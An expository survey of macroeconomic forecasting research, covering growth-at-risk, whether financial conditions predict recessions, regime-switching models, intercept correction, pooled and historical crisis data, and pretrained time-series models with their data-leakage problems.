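Financial indexes usually move with indicators of output and employment, so a financial index may look informative only because it duplicates them. In *When Is Growth at Risk?* (Brookings Institution, 2020), Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues tried to isolate what the financial data add. They extracted two factors from a large set of US series. The global factor is common to real, financial and price data, and the financial factor contains only the movements in financial series that the global factor does not explain. They then applied the method from *Vulnerable Growth* to three models: growth alone, growth with the global factor, and growth with both factors.

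None of the three models gave a useful early signal of a recession between 1984 and 2019. Their one-quarter-ahead forecasts all gave a low probability to the fall in output at the start of 2008. The two models with factors lowered their mean forecasts sharply during that recession, but the one with the financial factor did no better than the other. The estimated variance rose a few quarters late, after credit spreads had jumped in the last quarter of 2008. Forecasts four quarters ahead reacted even later, although the financial factor improved their scores very slightly.

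A second test used real-time data from 2005 to 2019 and followed the calendar of data releases. Financial data improved the density nowcasts only marginally and did not noticeably improve the point nowcasts. The model received share prices and credit spreads one day after the end of each month, earlier than employment (5 days), industrial production (16 days) and consumer spending (30 days). But surveys of purchasing managers, which track output closely, also arrived after one day.

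Plagborg-Møller and colleagues then tested how precisely they could estimate the shape of the distribution. They fitted a skewed $t$ distribution in which growth and the two factors could change the location, width and skewness. With data from 1975 to 2019, they could estimate the mean fairly precisely. Their estimates of the standard deviation were so uncertain that, as co-author Giovanni Ricco said in the discussion, one could draw a flat line through the uncertainty band. The estimated probability of a recession rose and fell almost entirely because the mean changed. The gap between expected shortfall and the mean hardly changed.

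This finding also applies to Carriero and colleagues' explanation. A symmetric distribution with a falling mean produces the volatile lower quantile only if its variance rises at the same time, and that rise in variance is hard to estimate.

To study more crises, they collected up to 34 predictors for each of 13 rich countries from 1980 to 2018. These countries had 99 country-years of banking crises, while the US had only two such crises over roughly the same period. Even by a lenient standard, only share prices, apart from past growth, helped to predict average growth in more than half of the countries. By the same standard, only the term spread helped to predict volatility in more than five countries. Some other predictors had opposite effects in different countries.

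The 13-country data lack corporate borrowing spreads, an important gap that the paper acknowledges. This kind of variable allowed structural models to detect the collapse of late 2008. In the richer US data, the spread on the safest corporate bonds was the strongest predictor of volatility, though even its effect might have been close to zero.

### What happened in early 2020

The pandemic allowed an unusually clean comparison of financial data with surveys and economic indicators. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues made forecasts on the first business days of February, March and April 2020. At the start of April, the published surveys and indicators covered only January and February, before the lockdowns, while financial data covered March.

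The model without financial data barely changed its forecasts for the first two quarters of 2020. The model with financial data shifted its forecasts towards lower growth in April, so the earlier arrival of financial data did help. But the shift was far smaller than the fall in output, and by then the lockdowns were already widely known. Financial markets had begun to show signs of trouble only in late February, days before several US states took drastic measures.

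Financial data did not give the same advantage in 2008 because other data already showed the downturn. When the model updated its estimate for the last quarter of that year in January 2009, it already had data on the real economy for October and November, which showed a fall in output. Financial data for December only confirmed it. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues conclude that markets do not foresee recessions but price in the risk only once it is apparent.

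### How defenders answered

Nellie Liang, who had co-written earlier research on growth-at-risk, replies in the same volume. Her main technical objection is that the global factor already includes financial data, so the test measures only what financial variables add beyond that factor. This matters a great deal when financial and real series move together. If a financial index and a real one have a correlation of 0.9, removing what the real index explains leaves only 19% of the financial index's variance.

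Liang instead used a Chicago Fed index of real activity that contains no financial series, and removed its influence from the financial conditions index. In her quantile regressions for growth one quarter ahead, the remaining movements in financial conditions still lowered the 5% quantile significantly more than the median. Financial conditions are therefore related to the lower tail of growth even after allowing for real activity. However, the regressions do not show that this relationship would have improved forecasts at the time, because she fitted them to the whole period since 1975 and few quarters had very tight conditions.

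Reichlin replied in the discussion that an earlier paper of hers had used the same data as *Vulnerable Growth* and had also found little out-of-sample benefit. If so, the Brookings paper's negative result cannot be due only to how it constructs its factors.

Liang also disputes what the imprecise estimates mean. Estimates of the standard deviation are least precise around recessions, which matter most to policymakers, and she sees this as a reason for more research. She adds that the paper tests many related variables against one another without grouping them by the risk they measure. Ben Bernanke's study of the 2008 crisis did group them, and found that measures of panic in funding and credit markets predicted the economy better than measures of banks' and households' balance sheets.

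She argues more broadly that a crisis needs both a shock and a fragile financial system that amplifies it. She agrees that nobody can reliably predict the shock, but says an indicator such as bank leverage can show how much damage one would do, and regulators can respond by requiring banks to hold more capital. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues accept this, and say their results are no reason to stop limiting financial fragility.

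Mark Gertler, the other discussant, found the forecasting result convincing and explained why an early signal may be hard to find. Credit growth tends to rise about three years before a financial crisis, but most credit booms end harmlessly. In data he cited, a crisis followed two years of above-average credit growth in 4.9% of cases, compared with 2.8% otherwise. Credit spreads are more reliable, but they start to rise only shortly before the crisis, which leaves little time to act.

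Gertler also points out that policy can make credit spreads a less reliable signal of output. In March 2020 the spread on medium-grade US corporate bonds rose from about 2 percentage points to nearly 4.25. Spreads fell by about one point after the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds, although the economy had not recovered. A model fitted to earlier recessions would forecast higher output in response to that fall.

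### A corrected estimator and 122 years of forecasts

Tobias Adrian, who co-wrote *Vulnerable Growth*, has since criticised its method. In *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025) prove that the method's second and third steps are inconsistent. If every quantile is a linear function of growth and financial conditions, the tails must be equally fat in every quarter. But the method fits a skewed $t$ distribution with a new value of $\nu$, which controls how fat the tails are, each quarter.

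Their alternative estimates each tail separately. For the lower tail, it takes outcomes below a threshold, such as the worst 10%, and assumes that the chance of even worse outcomes declines as a power of their distance from median growth. The estimate of the quantile $\tau$ is

$$Q(\tau)=m-(m-c)\left(\frac{\tau}{p}\right)^{-1/v}$$

where $m$ is median growth, $c$ is the threshold, and $p$ is the probability of growth below the threshold under current conditions. The exponent $v$ also depends on current conditions, and a low $v$ means a fat tail.

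Suppose median growth is 3%, the threshold is −2%, $p$ is 10% and $v$ is 4. The 5% quantile is then $3-5\times 2^{1/4}$, or −2.9%. If tighter financial conditions double $p$ to 20%, the quantile falls to −4.1%. If they instead make the tail fatter, reducing $v$ to 2, the quantile also falls to −4.1%. The older method cannot consistently represent the second effect.

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang compared the two methods in year-ahead forecasts for 488 quarters from 1895 to 2016, using an index of financial stress based on old newspapers. About 49 outcomes should have fallen outside the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles. With the new method 48 did, but with the older one only 27 did, so its intervals were too wide. Much of the improvement came after 1945, when growth became steadier and the new intervals narrowed while the old ones stayed wide.

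The methods also give different estimates of how severe a crisis could be. When growth is at its median and financial stress is at its late-2008 level, the 5% quantile of growth for the following year is −10.2% under the older method and −4.6% under the new one. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang consider the first figure implausible because the worst growth rate in their data is −7.2%.

Good overall coverage does not prove that the new intervals shifted down before output fell, or that they were wide enough in the worst years. After the late 1929 stock-market crash, the older method's range for the change in output in 1930 was −6.4% to 6.8%, and the new method's was −2.5% to 0.9%. The paper calls the narrower range more plausible, but output fell by far more than 2.5% that year. The older range was also too optimistic, but by less. The test also ends before the pandemic.

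### New tests of tail forecasts for the G7

In *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall*, Du, Escanciano and Pei (2026) test whether a forecast of the tail has left out useful information. They forecast average growth in the worst 10% of outcomes for the G7 economies with two models. One uses only the last four values of GDP growth. The other can also use predictors that a lasso selects from four lags of 15 further series, including financial conditions, credit, investment and inflation.

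Nobody observes an expected shortfall, since each quarter has just one outcome. They therefore construct a substitute from the outcome $y$ and the forecast $q$ of the 10% quantile:

$$y^* = q + \frac{1}{0.1}\,(y-q) \ \text{ if } y\le q, \qquad y^* = q \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose $q$ is −1%, and growth is 2% in nine quarters and −3% in the tenth. Then $y^*$ is −1% in each of the first nine quarters and −21% in the tenth. Its average is −3%, which equals average growth in the worst tenth of the quarters. If a forecast of expected shortfall is correct, the difference between $y^*$ and the forecast should be unrelated to anything known in advance. Du and colleagues test whether this difference is related to the financial conditions index, investment growth or the term spread, correcting for errors in estimating the models.

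The test rejected the growth-only model for the US (p = 0.0009), and the result remained significant after adjusting for 14 such tests. For Italy, the p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.09 after adjusting for seven countries. The results for the other five countries were not significant.

This partly supports the view that financial conditions warn of a fall in output. However, the strongest individual result for the US came from investment growth, which measures real activity rather than financial conditions, so the finding could also support Plagborg-Møller and colleagues. Only five of the 70 US outcomes from 2002 to 2019 fell below the forecast 10% quantile, and the period includes only one recession. The test also used revised data, which forecasters would not have had at the time.

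The extra information also did not reliably improve the forecasts. In the US, Canada and France, the lasso selected no additional predictors for expected shortfall, so both models gave the same forecasts. The larger model was more accurate in Japan and less accurate in Germany, Italy and the UK. A smaller model, restricted to the three tested indicators, reduced one measure of US forecast error by 3.3%, but Du and colleagues chose this model after seeing the test results.

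### Timing, horizon and the number of recessions

The two sides disagree partly about how early a signal has to be. Credit spreads that jump in the same month that output falls come too late to help prevent the recession, but they can still help a central bank that has to set interest rates before the GDP figure is published, as in April 2020. They can also improve forecast intervals, which are useful even if they widen a quarter late.

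Financial variables lead output by different lengths of time, so the forecast horizon matters. The tests mostly cover one to four quarters, while several studies that Liang cites measure credit growth over two to four years. Another paper by three of the Brookings authors reported that the leverage part of the Chicago Fed index helped to predict the variance of growth, but the market-risk and credit-risk parts did not. Slow-moving measures of debt may therefore contain some information about the size of a future fall in output, even if they cannot predict when it will happen.

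The IMF and policy institutions in many countries have adopted growth-at-risk to monitor risks. This use is closer to Liang's view of it as a gauge of vulnerability than to its original promise as a forecast. Central banks have been slower to build it into their main forecasts. As of 2026, for example, Federal Reserve Board staff still did not adjust their forecast intervals for current financial conditions.

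The out-of-sample tests contain little evidence on recessions, as the next table shows. Its last column counts the US recessions that began in each test period, by NBER dates.

| Test | Forecast period | Quarters ahead | Data | US recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vulnerable Growth* | 1993–2015 | 1 and 4 | Revised | 2 |
| Carriero and colleagues | 1985–2018 | 1 and 4 | Real-time | 3 |
| Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, long test | 1984–2019 | 1 and 4 | Revised | 3 |
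| Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, nowcasts | 2005–2019 | 0 and 1 | Real-time | 1 |
| Adrian, Sasaki and Wang | 1895–2016 | 4 | Revised | 24 |
| Du and colleagues | 2002–2019 | 1 | Revised | 1 |

Only the test that starts in 1895 covers more than three recessions, and most of those happened under a very different financial system. The 2008 financial crisis strongly influences the results of the other tests. With so few cases, financial conditions may have an effect even if a test finds no significant one, and a good score in 2008 does not show that the next recession will follow a rise in credit spreads. The US has had a recession about every six and a half years since 1948, so at that rate ten more would take until about 2090.

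## Can a model trained on calm periods anticipate a change of regime?

Models and forecasters have rarely predicted a change of regime. They do better at detecting one after it has begun and at adapting afterwards, and a method can be good at one task and bad at the others. Predicting a recession requires a warning sign that has worked before. Detecting one means judging from a few weak figures whether growth has changed or the economy has just had a bad quarter. To adapt, a model has to stop pulling its forecasts back towards an average that no longer applies.

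### How often forecasters foresaw a recession

Three crises are too few to establish how often forecasters predict recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines 153 recessions in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts any calendar year in which output fell as a recession, and 12% of all the years met that definition. The table shows how the average private forecast in *Consensus Forecasts* performed. Errors are outcomes minus forecasts, in percentage points.

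| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | False alarms | Average error in recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | −5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | −4.8 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | −2.0 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | −0.4 |

Forecasters predicted none of the 70 recessions before 2008 when they made their forecasts in April of the previous year. All five correct predictions came between 2008 and 2014, when output in some countries fell for several years in a row (six in Greece), so some of them may have been predictions that a recession would continue.

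Counting recessions this way could be unfair to forecasters, because a point forecast falls below zero only when a recession is quite likely. Suppose growth would be 3% in an expansion and −3% in a recession. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance of recession then predicts 0.6%. But in the April before a recession year, the average forecast was about 3%, close to the forecasts for other years. The two sets of forecasts started to diverge only around the middle of that year, so in April forecasters had apparently not noticed any unusual risk.

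The IMF did no better, predicting six of the 153 recessions in April of the year before, and its errors had a correlation of more than 0.9 with those of private forecasters. A private economist's count, reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), is harsher. It found that by the spring of the year they occurred, the IMF was projecting 111 downturns, fewer than a quarter of the actual number. An and colleagues found that it had predicted 81 of 153 at the same stage. The harsher count includes countries where data are scarce, such as Nauru and Papua New Guinea, which may explain much of the difference.

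The 153 recessions are also not 153 independent tests, since 40 of them happened in 2009.

Some of An and colleagues' results narrow down why forecasters miss recessions, though they do not claim to know the reason. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference. Forecasters also missed booms. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. If they missed recessions only because a false alarm would hurt their reputation, they should have had less trouble with booms. An and colleagues take this as some support for the view that forecasters lack information rather than the incentive to predict recessions.

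Forecasters could also be too slow to accept news, in which case one revision would help to predict the next. On average, when forecasters revised a forecast by 1 point between October and April, they revised it by another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. In recession years, the first revision barely predicted the second, but forecasters still cut their forecasts between April and October by 1.6 points more than in other years. This suggests that much of the bad news was new to them.

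### What calm data cannot teach

Suppose growth $y_t$ depends on a familiar predictor $x_t$ and on a second variable $d_t$, such as the severity of a lockdown:

$$y_t = a + b x_t + c d_t + \varepsilon_t$$

If $d_t$ was zero in every past quarter, then $c\,d_t$ was also zero, so every value of $c$ fits the data equally well. Least squares gives no unique estimate of $c$, ridge regression sets $c$ to zero because that minimises the penalty, and a Bayesian model returns its prior for $c$. Adding more quarters in which $d_t$ was zero would not change this.

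More often, the variable has moved, but only a little. The standard error of the estimated effect of $x$ is

$$\text{SE}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the shocks. Suppose a rise of one point in the credit spread lowers quarterly growth by 0.3 points. In 80 calm quarters, the spread has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and shocks to growth have one of 0.6. The standard error is then 0.22, so the estimated effect would typically not be statistically significant. A forecaster who keeps only significant predictors would probably drop the credit spread. Adding four crisis quarters with a spread 4 points above its old average reduces the standard error to 0.07, and the effect becomes clear. In this example, four crisis quarters contain much more information about the effect than 80 calm ones.

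This may be one reason few forecasters used models with financial frictions before 2008. More flexible models cannot solve the problem, because they too have to learn the effect of a large rise in spreads from data that contain no such rise. Data from a single crisis can also mislead a model, as happened with the models that wrongly predicted a slump in UK housing costs in 2020.

### Recognising a recession that has begun

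The economist James Hamilton published the standard model for recognising a change of regime in 1989. In its simplest form, growth varies around one average in expansions and another in recessions:

$$y_t = \mu_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad s_t \in \{E, R\}$$

Nobody observes the regime $s_t$ directly. In the model, it changes at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose an expansion has a 5% chance of turning into a recession each quarter, and a recession has a 75% chance of continuing. Expansions then last 20 quarters on average, and recessions last four.

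Each quarter, the model updates the probability of recession in two steps. It first calculates $p_t$, the probability before the new growth figure arrives, from last quarter's probability $\pi_{t-1}$. It then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p_t = 0.05(1-\pi_{t-1}) + 0.75\,\pi_{t-1}, \qquad \pi_t = \frac{p_t f_R(y_t)}{p_t f_R(y_t) + (1-p_t) f_E(y_t)}$$

Here $f_R$ and $f_E$ are the densities of growth in recessions and expansions. As in the earlier example, average growth is 0.8% in expansions and −0.6% in recessions, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points in both. The probability of recession starts at 2%, and two weak quarters follow.

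| | First weak quarter | Second weak quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | −0.2% | −0.5% |
| Probability of recession before the figure | 6% | 18% |
| Density in a recession relative to an expansion | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| Probability of recession after the figure | 18% | 69% |

After one quarter of falling output, the model still gives an expansion a much higher probability than a recession, because recessions are rare and expansions sometimes include a bad quarter. Recession becomes more likely than expansion only once the data show a second quarter of falling output. Statistical agencies publish GDP about a month after the quarter ends, so the model detects the recession about seven months after it began. Even then, the model forecasts growth of about 0.1% for the next quarter, because the economy might not be in recession or the recession might be about to end.

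After a sudden fall in output of 9.0%, like the one in the second quarter of 2020, the model would immediately put the probability of recession at almost 100%. But it would then forecast growth of about −0.3% for the next quarter, based on the assumption that the quarter would resemble an ordinary recession. Output actually grew by about 7.5% that quarter.

This model cannot predict a recession. During a healthy expansion, it puts the chance of a recession next quarter at 5% or 6%, however much debt has built up. Some later versions let this probability depend on a leading indicator such as the term spread, but they predict recessions only as well as the indicator does.

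Real data add to the delay. In 2008, Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger tested a related model on US data as they stood at the time. It combined several monthly indicators in one factor and let the factor's average switch between regimes. The model would have matched the NBER's dates for recessions over the previous 30 years closely. Its clear gain in speed over the NBER was in recognising the ends of recessions. A model that is no faster than the NBER at recognising the start is too slow for most purposes, as the NBER's own dates show:

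| Start of recession | NBER announced the start | End of recession |
|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | April 1991 | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | June 2009 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | April 2020 |

Only in the longest of these recessions did the announcement come well before the end.

Hamilton also publishes a recession index that uses only US GDP. To allow for data revisions, he calculates it for each quarter only after the next quarter's figure has appeared, and he declares a recession when the probability exceeds 67%. The result for the quarter in which Lehman Brothers failed therefore came at the end of January 2009, 13 months after the recession began and two months after the NBER's announcement. Waiting makes false alarms less likely. With a threshold of 15%, a forecaster would have reacted to the first weak quarter in the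 example, but also to many harmless ones.

### When the average has moved

A model can go on making errors long after a change of regime. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that shifts in the average to which a model returns do the most damage to forecasts. Take an autoregression written in terms of its long-run average $\mu$:

$$y_t = \mu + \phi(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

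If the true average changes to $\mu^*$ but the model keeps the old one, the average error of forecasts made $h$ quarters ahead is

$$(1-\phi^h)(\mu^* - \mu)$$

Suppose average growth falls from 0.8% to 0.4% a quarter, and $\phi$ is 0.3. Forecasts one quarter ahead are then too high by 0.28 percentage points on average, and forecasts a year ahead by almost the full 0.4 points. Each quarter, the model again forecasts a return to 0.8%, as if the weak growth were temporary. Something like this happened after 2009, when many forecasters overestimated US growth year after year.

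Refitting the model corrects the average only slowly. With 100 quarters from the old regime and eight from the new one, the estimated average is 0.77%. After 20 quarters in the new regime it is still 0.73%.

Intercept correction is a faster remedy. The forecaster adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the last forecast was 0.5 points too high, the forecaster lowers the next one by 0.5 points. This removes the bias, but it also carries the last quarter's random shock into the forecast. If the bias is $\delta$ and the shocks have a variance of $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error changes from $\sigma^2 + \delta^2$ to $2\sigma^2$. Correction therefore improves accuracy only when the bias is larger than the standard deviation of the shocks. The table shows the RMSE when that standard deviation is 0.6 points.

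| Bias in the model's forecasts | No correction | Adding the latest error | Adding the average of the last four errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| −0.28 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| −1.5 | 1.62 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

For the moderate shift in the example, adding the latest error makes the forecasts worse. Averaging four errors reduces the noise, but the forecaster has to wait a year for all four to come from the new regime.

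Intercept correction adds the last error to the next forecast, on the assumption that the error will recur, so it is most harmful after a large shock that does not last. Suppose a model predicted growth of 0.5% for both the second and the third quarter of 2020. Its error for the second quarter was −9.5 points, so the corrected forecast for the third is −9.0%. Output actually grew by 7.5%, so the correction increases the error from 7 points to 16.5. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether the last error will recur.

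### Correcting forecasts for 2020 with errors from 2008

Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, adjusted their pandemic forecasts using errors from the financial crisis. They reasoned that both episodes involved very large shocks and a sharp rise in uncertainty, so models might fail in similar ways. Their models predict quarterly GDP from one monthly indicator at a time, such as industrial production or the credit spread. To each forecast they added the error that the same model had made at the same horizon when forecasting from the third quarter of 2008 onwards. For example, if a model's forecast for the last quarter of 2008 had been 5 points too high, they subtracted 5 points from its forecast for the second quarter of 2020.

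They also tried a "similarity" method, which estimates the models only on the years around the financial crisis. The table shows average US nowcasts for the first quarter of 2020, made with monthly data up to March. The first official estimate was an annual rate of −4.8%.

| Indicator | Uncorrected | Corrected with 2008 error | Estimated on crisis years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3 | −0.5 | −4.2 |
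| Employment | 2.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Credit spread | −0.4 | −2.9 | 1.2 |
| Share-price volatility | −0.3 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Purchasing managers' survey | 2.1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Financial conditions index | 3.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

The correction improved five of the six nowcasts and reduced the average error from 5.6 points to 3.2. However, the official estimate was already known when Foroni and colleagues published their first version in June 2020, so this was not a blind test. Their forecasts for later quarters were a stricter test. They applied the same correction to the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, again at annual rates:

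| Quarter of 2020 | Survey | Corrected survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7 | −1.7 | −4.8 |
| Second | 2.1 | −7.4 | −31.4 |
| Third | 2.0 | −4.1 | +33.4 |

Correcting the forecasts with the models' errors from 2008 moved them in the right direction while output was falling, though not nearly far enough, and in the wrong direction once output rebounded. The correction also made longer forecasts of the recovery worse. With industrial production as the indicator, nearly all the uncorrected models correctly predicted that US output would return to its old level during 2021, but the average corrected forecast stayed below that level until the end of 2022. The recovery from the 2008 crisis was slow, so the correction added a slow recovery to the forecast.

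The correction also made the models agree more. One common factor explained more than 94% of the variation among the corrected forecasts of GDP and investment, up from 65% before the correction. But the models agreed because they had all made similar errors in 2008, so their agreement was no evidence that they were right about 2021.

Foroni and colleagues say that such corrections can make forecasts worse when they are not needed, and recommend them only when there is good evidence of a crisis. Forecasters must therefore first recognise the new regime and then choose the right past crisis to compare it with.

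### Borrowing crises from other countries

If one country's history contains too few crises, a forecaster can add data from other countries. *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* (Fen and Undavia, 2022) combined data on GDP, consumption and unemployment from about 50 countries. This increased the data for one of their methods from 211 quarters to 2,581. They forecast US GDP growth from the last quarter of 2008 to the first quarter of 2020. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points. The automated method tries many machine learning models and keeps the one that does best on held-back data.

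| Model | One quarter ahead, US data | One quarter ahead, pooled data | Five quarters ahead, US data | Five quarters ahead, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, two lags | 2.53 | 2.57 | 3.13 | 2.72 |
| VAR, four lags | 2.99 | 2.37 | 3.08 | 2.63 |
| Recurrent neural network | 3.46 | 2.35 | 3.30 | 2.60 |
| Automated method | 2.41 | 1.97 | 2.92 | 2.61 |
| Factor model | 2.24 | | 2.86 | |
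| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.86 | | 2.65 | |

Pooling data across countries helped most models and cut the neural network's error one quarter ahead by about a third. When Fen and Undavia left the US out of the pool, the simple linear models still kept about 79% of the improvement. This suggests that output behaves similarly enough across countries for one country's history to help forecast another's.

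It is less clear that the models learned about crises. One quarter ahead, pooling data across countries did not improve the autoregression, which has three coefficients, and helped the neural network most, which has about 17,000 parameters. We would expect this if the extra data mainly stopped large models from memorising noise. According to Fen and Undavia, the neural network and the automated method forecast the 2008–09 recession well one quarter ahead, while the autoregression did not detect a change of regime. This is encouraging because their machine learning models were fitted only to data from before the steep fall. But the factor model also did well using 248 series from the US alone, so more indicators for one country were apparently as useful as data from more countries.

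The test covers one severe recession and ends just before output collapsed in the second quarter of 2020. The models also used revised data, which the professional forecasters did not have.

Pooling has a theoretical cost too. In 1995 Hashem Pesaran and Ron Smith warned that when countries differ, a pooled coefficient is an average that may not describe any of them. And 50 countries do not provide 50 independent crises. If the shocks to $n$ countries all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

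$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent countries. With 50 countries and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. A country that has a crisis of its own adds more than another country hit by the 2008 crisis.

### Borrowing crises from the past

Longer histories contain more separate crises. In *New Forecasting Methods for an Old Problem*, du Plessis and Fritsche (2022) collected 90 systemic financial crises in 17 countries between 1870 and 2016. They used 13 algorithms to predict them a year ahead from 12 indicators, such as investment, debt and interest rates. Random forests and boosted trees did best, with 77% of forecasts correct.

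That figure is easy to misread because crises began in only 3.6% of the years. Someone who never predicted a crisis would be right 96% of the time. In 1,000 years of data, a model that correctly identified 77% of both crisis years and calm years would predict 28 of 36 crises but also raise 222 false alarms, so only one alarm in nine would be followed by a crisis. Such a model could still help a regulator decide which countries to examine, but its alarms would not justify cutting a growth forecast by 5 points.

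The long history also shows that warning signs change. Debt, share prices and consumption were the most important predictors around 1900, while GDP per head and inflation have since become more important. Restricting the data to the latest 20 years gave better forecasts than using the whole past in the same way. Very old crises may therefore add variety to the data but also reflect relationships that no longer hold. Crises also cluster in time, and 12 of the 17 countries had one in 2007 or 2008.

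### Models pretrained on other time series

Pretrained time-series models borrow data from a much wider range of sources. Their developers train a large neural network on millions or billions of observations from series such as electricity use, road traffic, sales and weather. The network learns general patterns such as trends, cycles and sudden jumps. A forecaster then gives it the history of, say, US employment, and it predicts the next values without further training. In principle, such a model could have learned from thousands of collapses and rebounds outside economics.

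In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) tested six of these models, and newer versions of two of them, on 120 monthly US series from 1985 to 2019. The table shows each model's RMSE divided by that of an autoregression with one lag, for the median series and, in the last column, for the worst series.

| Model | Median, 1 month ahead | Median, 12 months ahead | Worst series, 1 month ahead |
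|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Factor model | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Chronos (Amazon) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Moirai, large version (Salesforce) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| TimesFM (Google) | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.02 | 1.01 | 7.27 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Moirai 2.0, small version | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Most of the original models were no better than the econometric ones, and some made very large errors for a few series. The newer versions are better. In the comparison of old and new versions, Chronos-2 had the lowest median ratio at every horizon.

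The most striking result is for housing starts a year ahead, where TimesFM's error was 48% of the autoregression's, compared with 86% for the Bayesian VAR and 99% for the factor model. TimesFM tracked the housing collapse of 2007–09, which the econometric models missed. However, Google released TimesFM in May 2024, so the model may have learned how the collapse unfolded from its training data. The result would be a rare case of a model predicting a change of regime if TimesFM had relied only on data from before the collapse.

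### Why pretraining spoils the test

An economist can refit a VAR for every forecast date, but a pretrained model has one fixed set of parameters, estimated from all the years in its training data. Giving it employment figures only up to August 2008 does not remove what it learned from later figures.

This "data leakage" can happen directly or indirectly. Three of the six models (Lag-Llama, Moirai and IBM's TTM) were trained on a large part of the database that contains the 120 test series, so their training data may include the numbers they were asked to predict. A model can also learn about a crisis indirectly, from other series. Electricity use, air travel and internet searches all changed abruptly in the spring of 2020. Even without US employment data, a model trained on these series could learn that a vertical fall like this is followed by a fast rebound, which no forecaster could have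 learned in March 2020.

Carriero and colleagues could not retrain the pretrained models on earlier data, so they gave the econometric models the same benefit of hindsight. They estimated the Bayesian VAR and the factor model on the whole period up to December 2022 and then "forecast" 1985–2019 again. With this hindsight, both models beat the autoregression for most series and horizons and clearly beat Moirai and TimesFM. The experiment shows that hindsight can affect accuracy more than the choice of model does, but it does not show how much hindsight the pretrained models used.

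The results for the pandemic are even harder to interpret, because the researchers left out forecasts made from March to June 2020, when the new regime was hardest to recognise, and the pretrained models' training data already included the pandemic. Moirai and Chronos did about as well as the econometric models between January 2020 and December 2022, a better relative performance than before, but all the models struggled to beat the autoregression.

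Pretrained models may be more useful for correcting forecasts after a shift than for foreseeing one. Carriero and colleagues also used them to predict the Bayesian VAR's errors, which they then added to its forecasts. This resembles intercept correction, except that the pretrained model estimates how much of the past errors will persist, whereas intercept correction carries the last error forward in full. One month ahead, the method reduced the worst ratio from 1.44 to 1.14 for Moirai and from 1.48 to 1.15 for TimesFM. The median improved only slightly on the VAR alone, and leakage could have contributed to these gains as well.

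A model pretrained only on artificial series could not have memorised 2008, so it could be tested fairly on past crises. Chronos-2 comes closest to this because most, but not all, of its training data are artificial. The alternative is to score models only on data published after their release. The six original models date from February to May 2024, and the evaluation by Carriero and colleagues ends in December 2022, so none of its results meet this condition. The most recent US recession in the NBER's list ended in April 2020, so even a test that met it could so far measure only how well these models forecast the US economy during an expansion.
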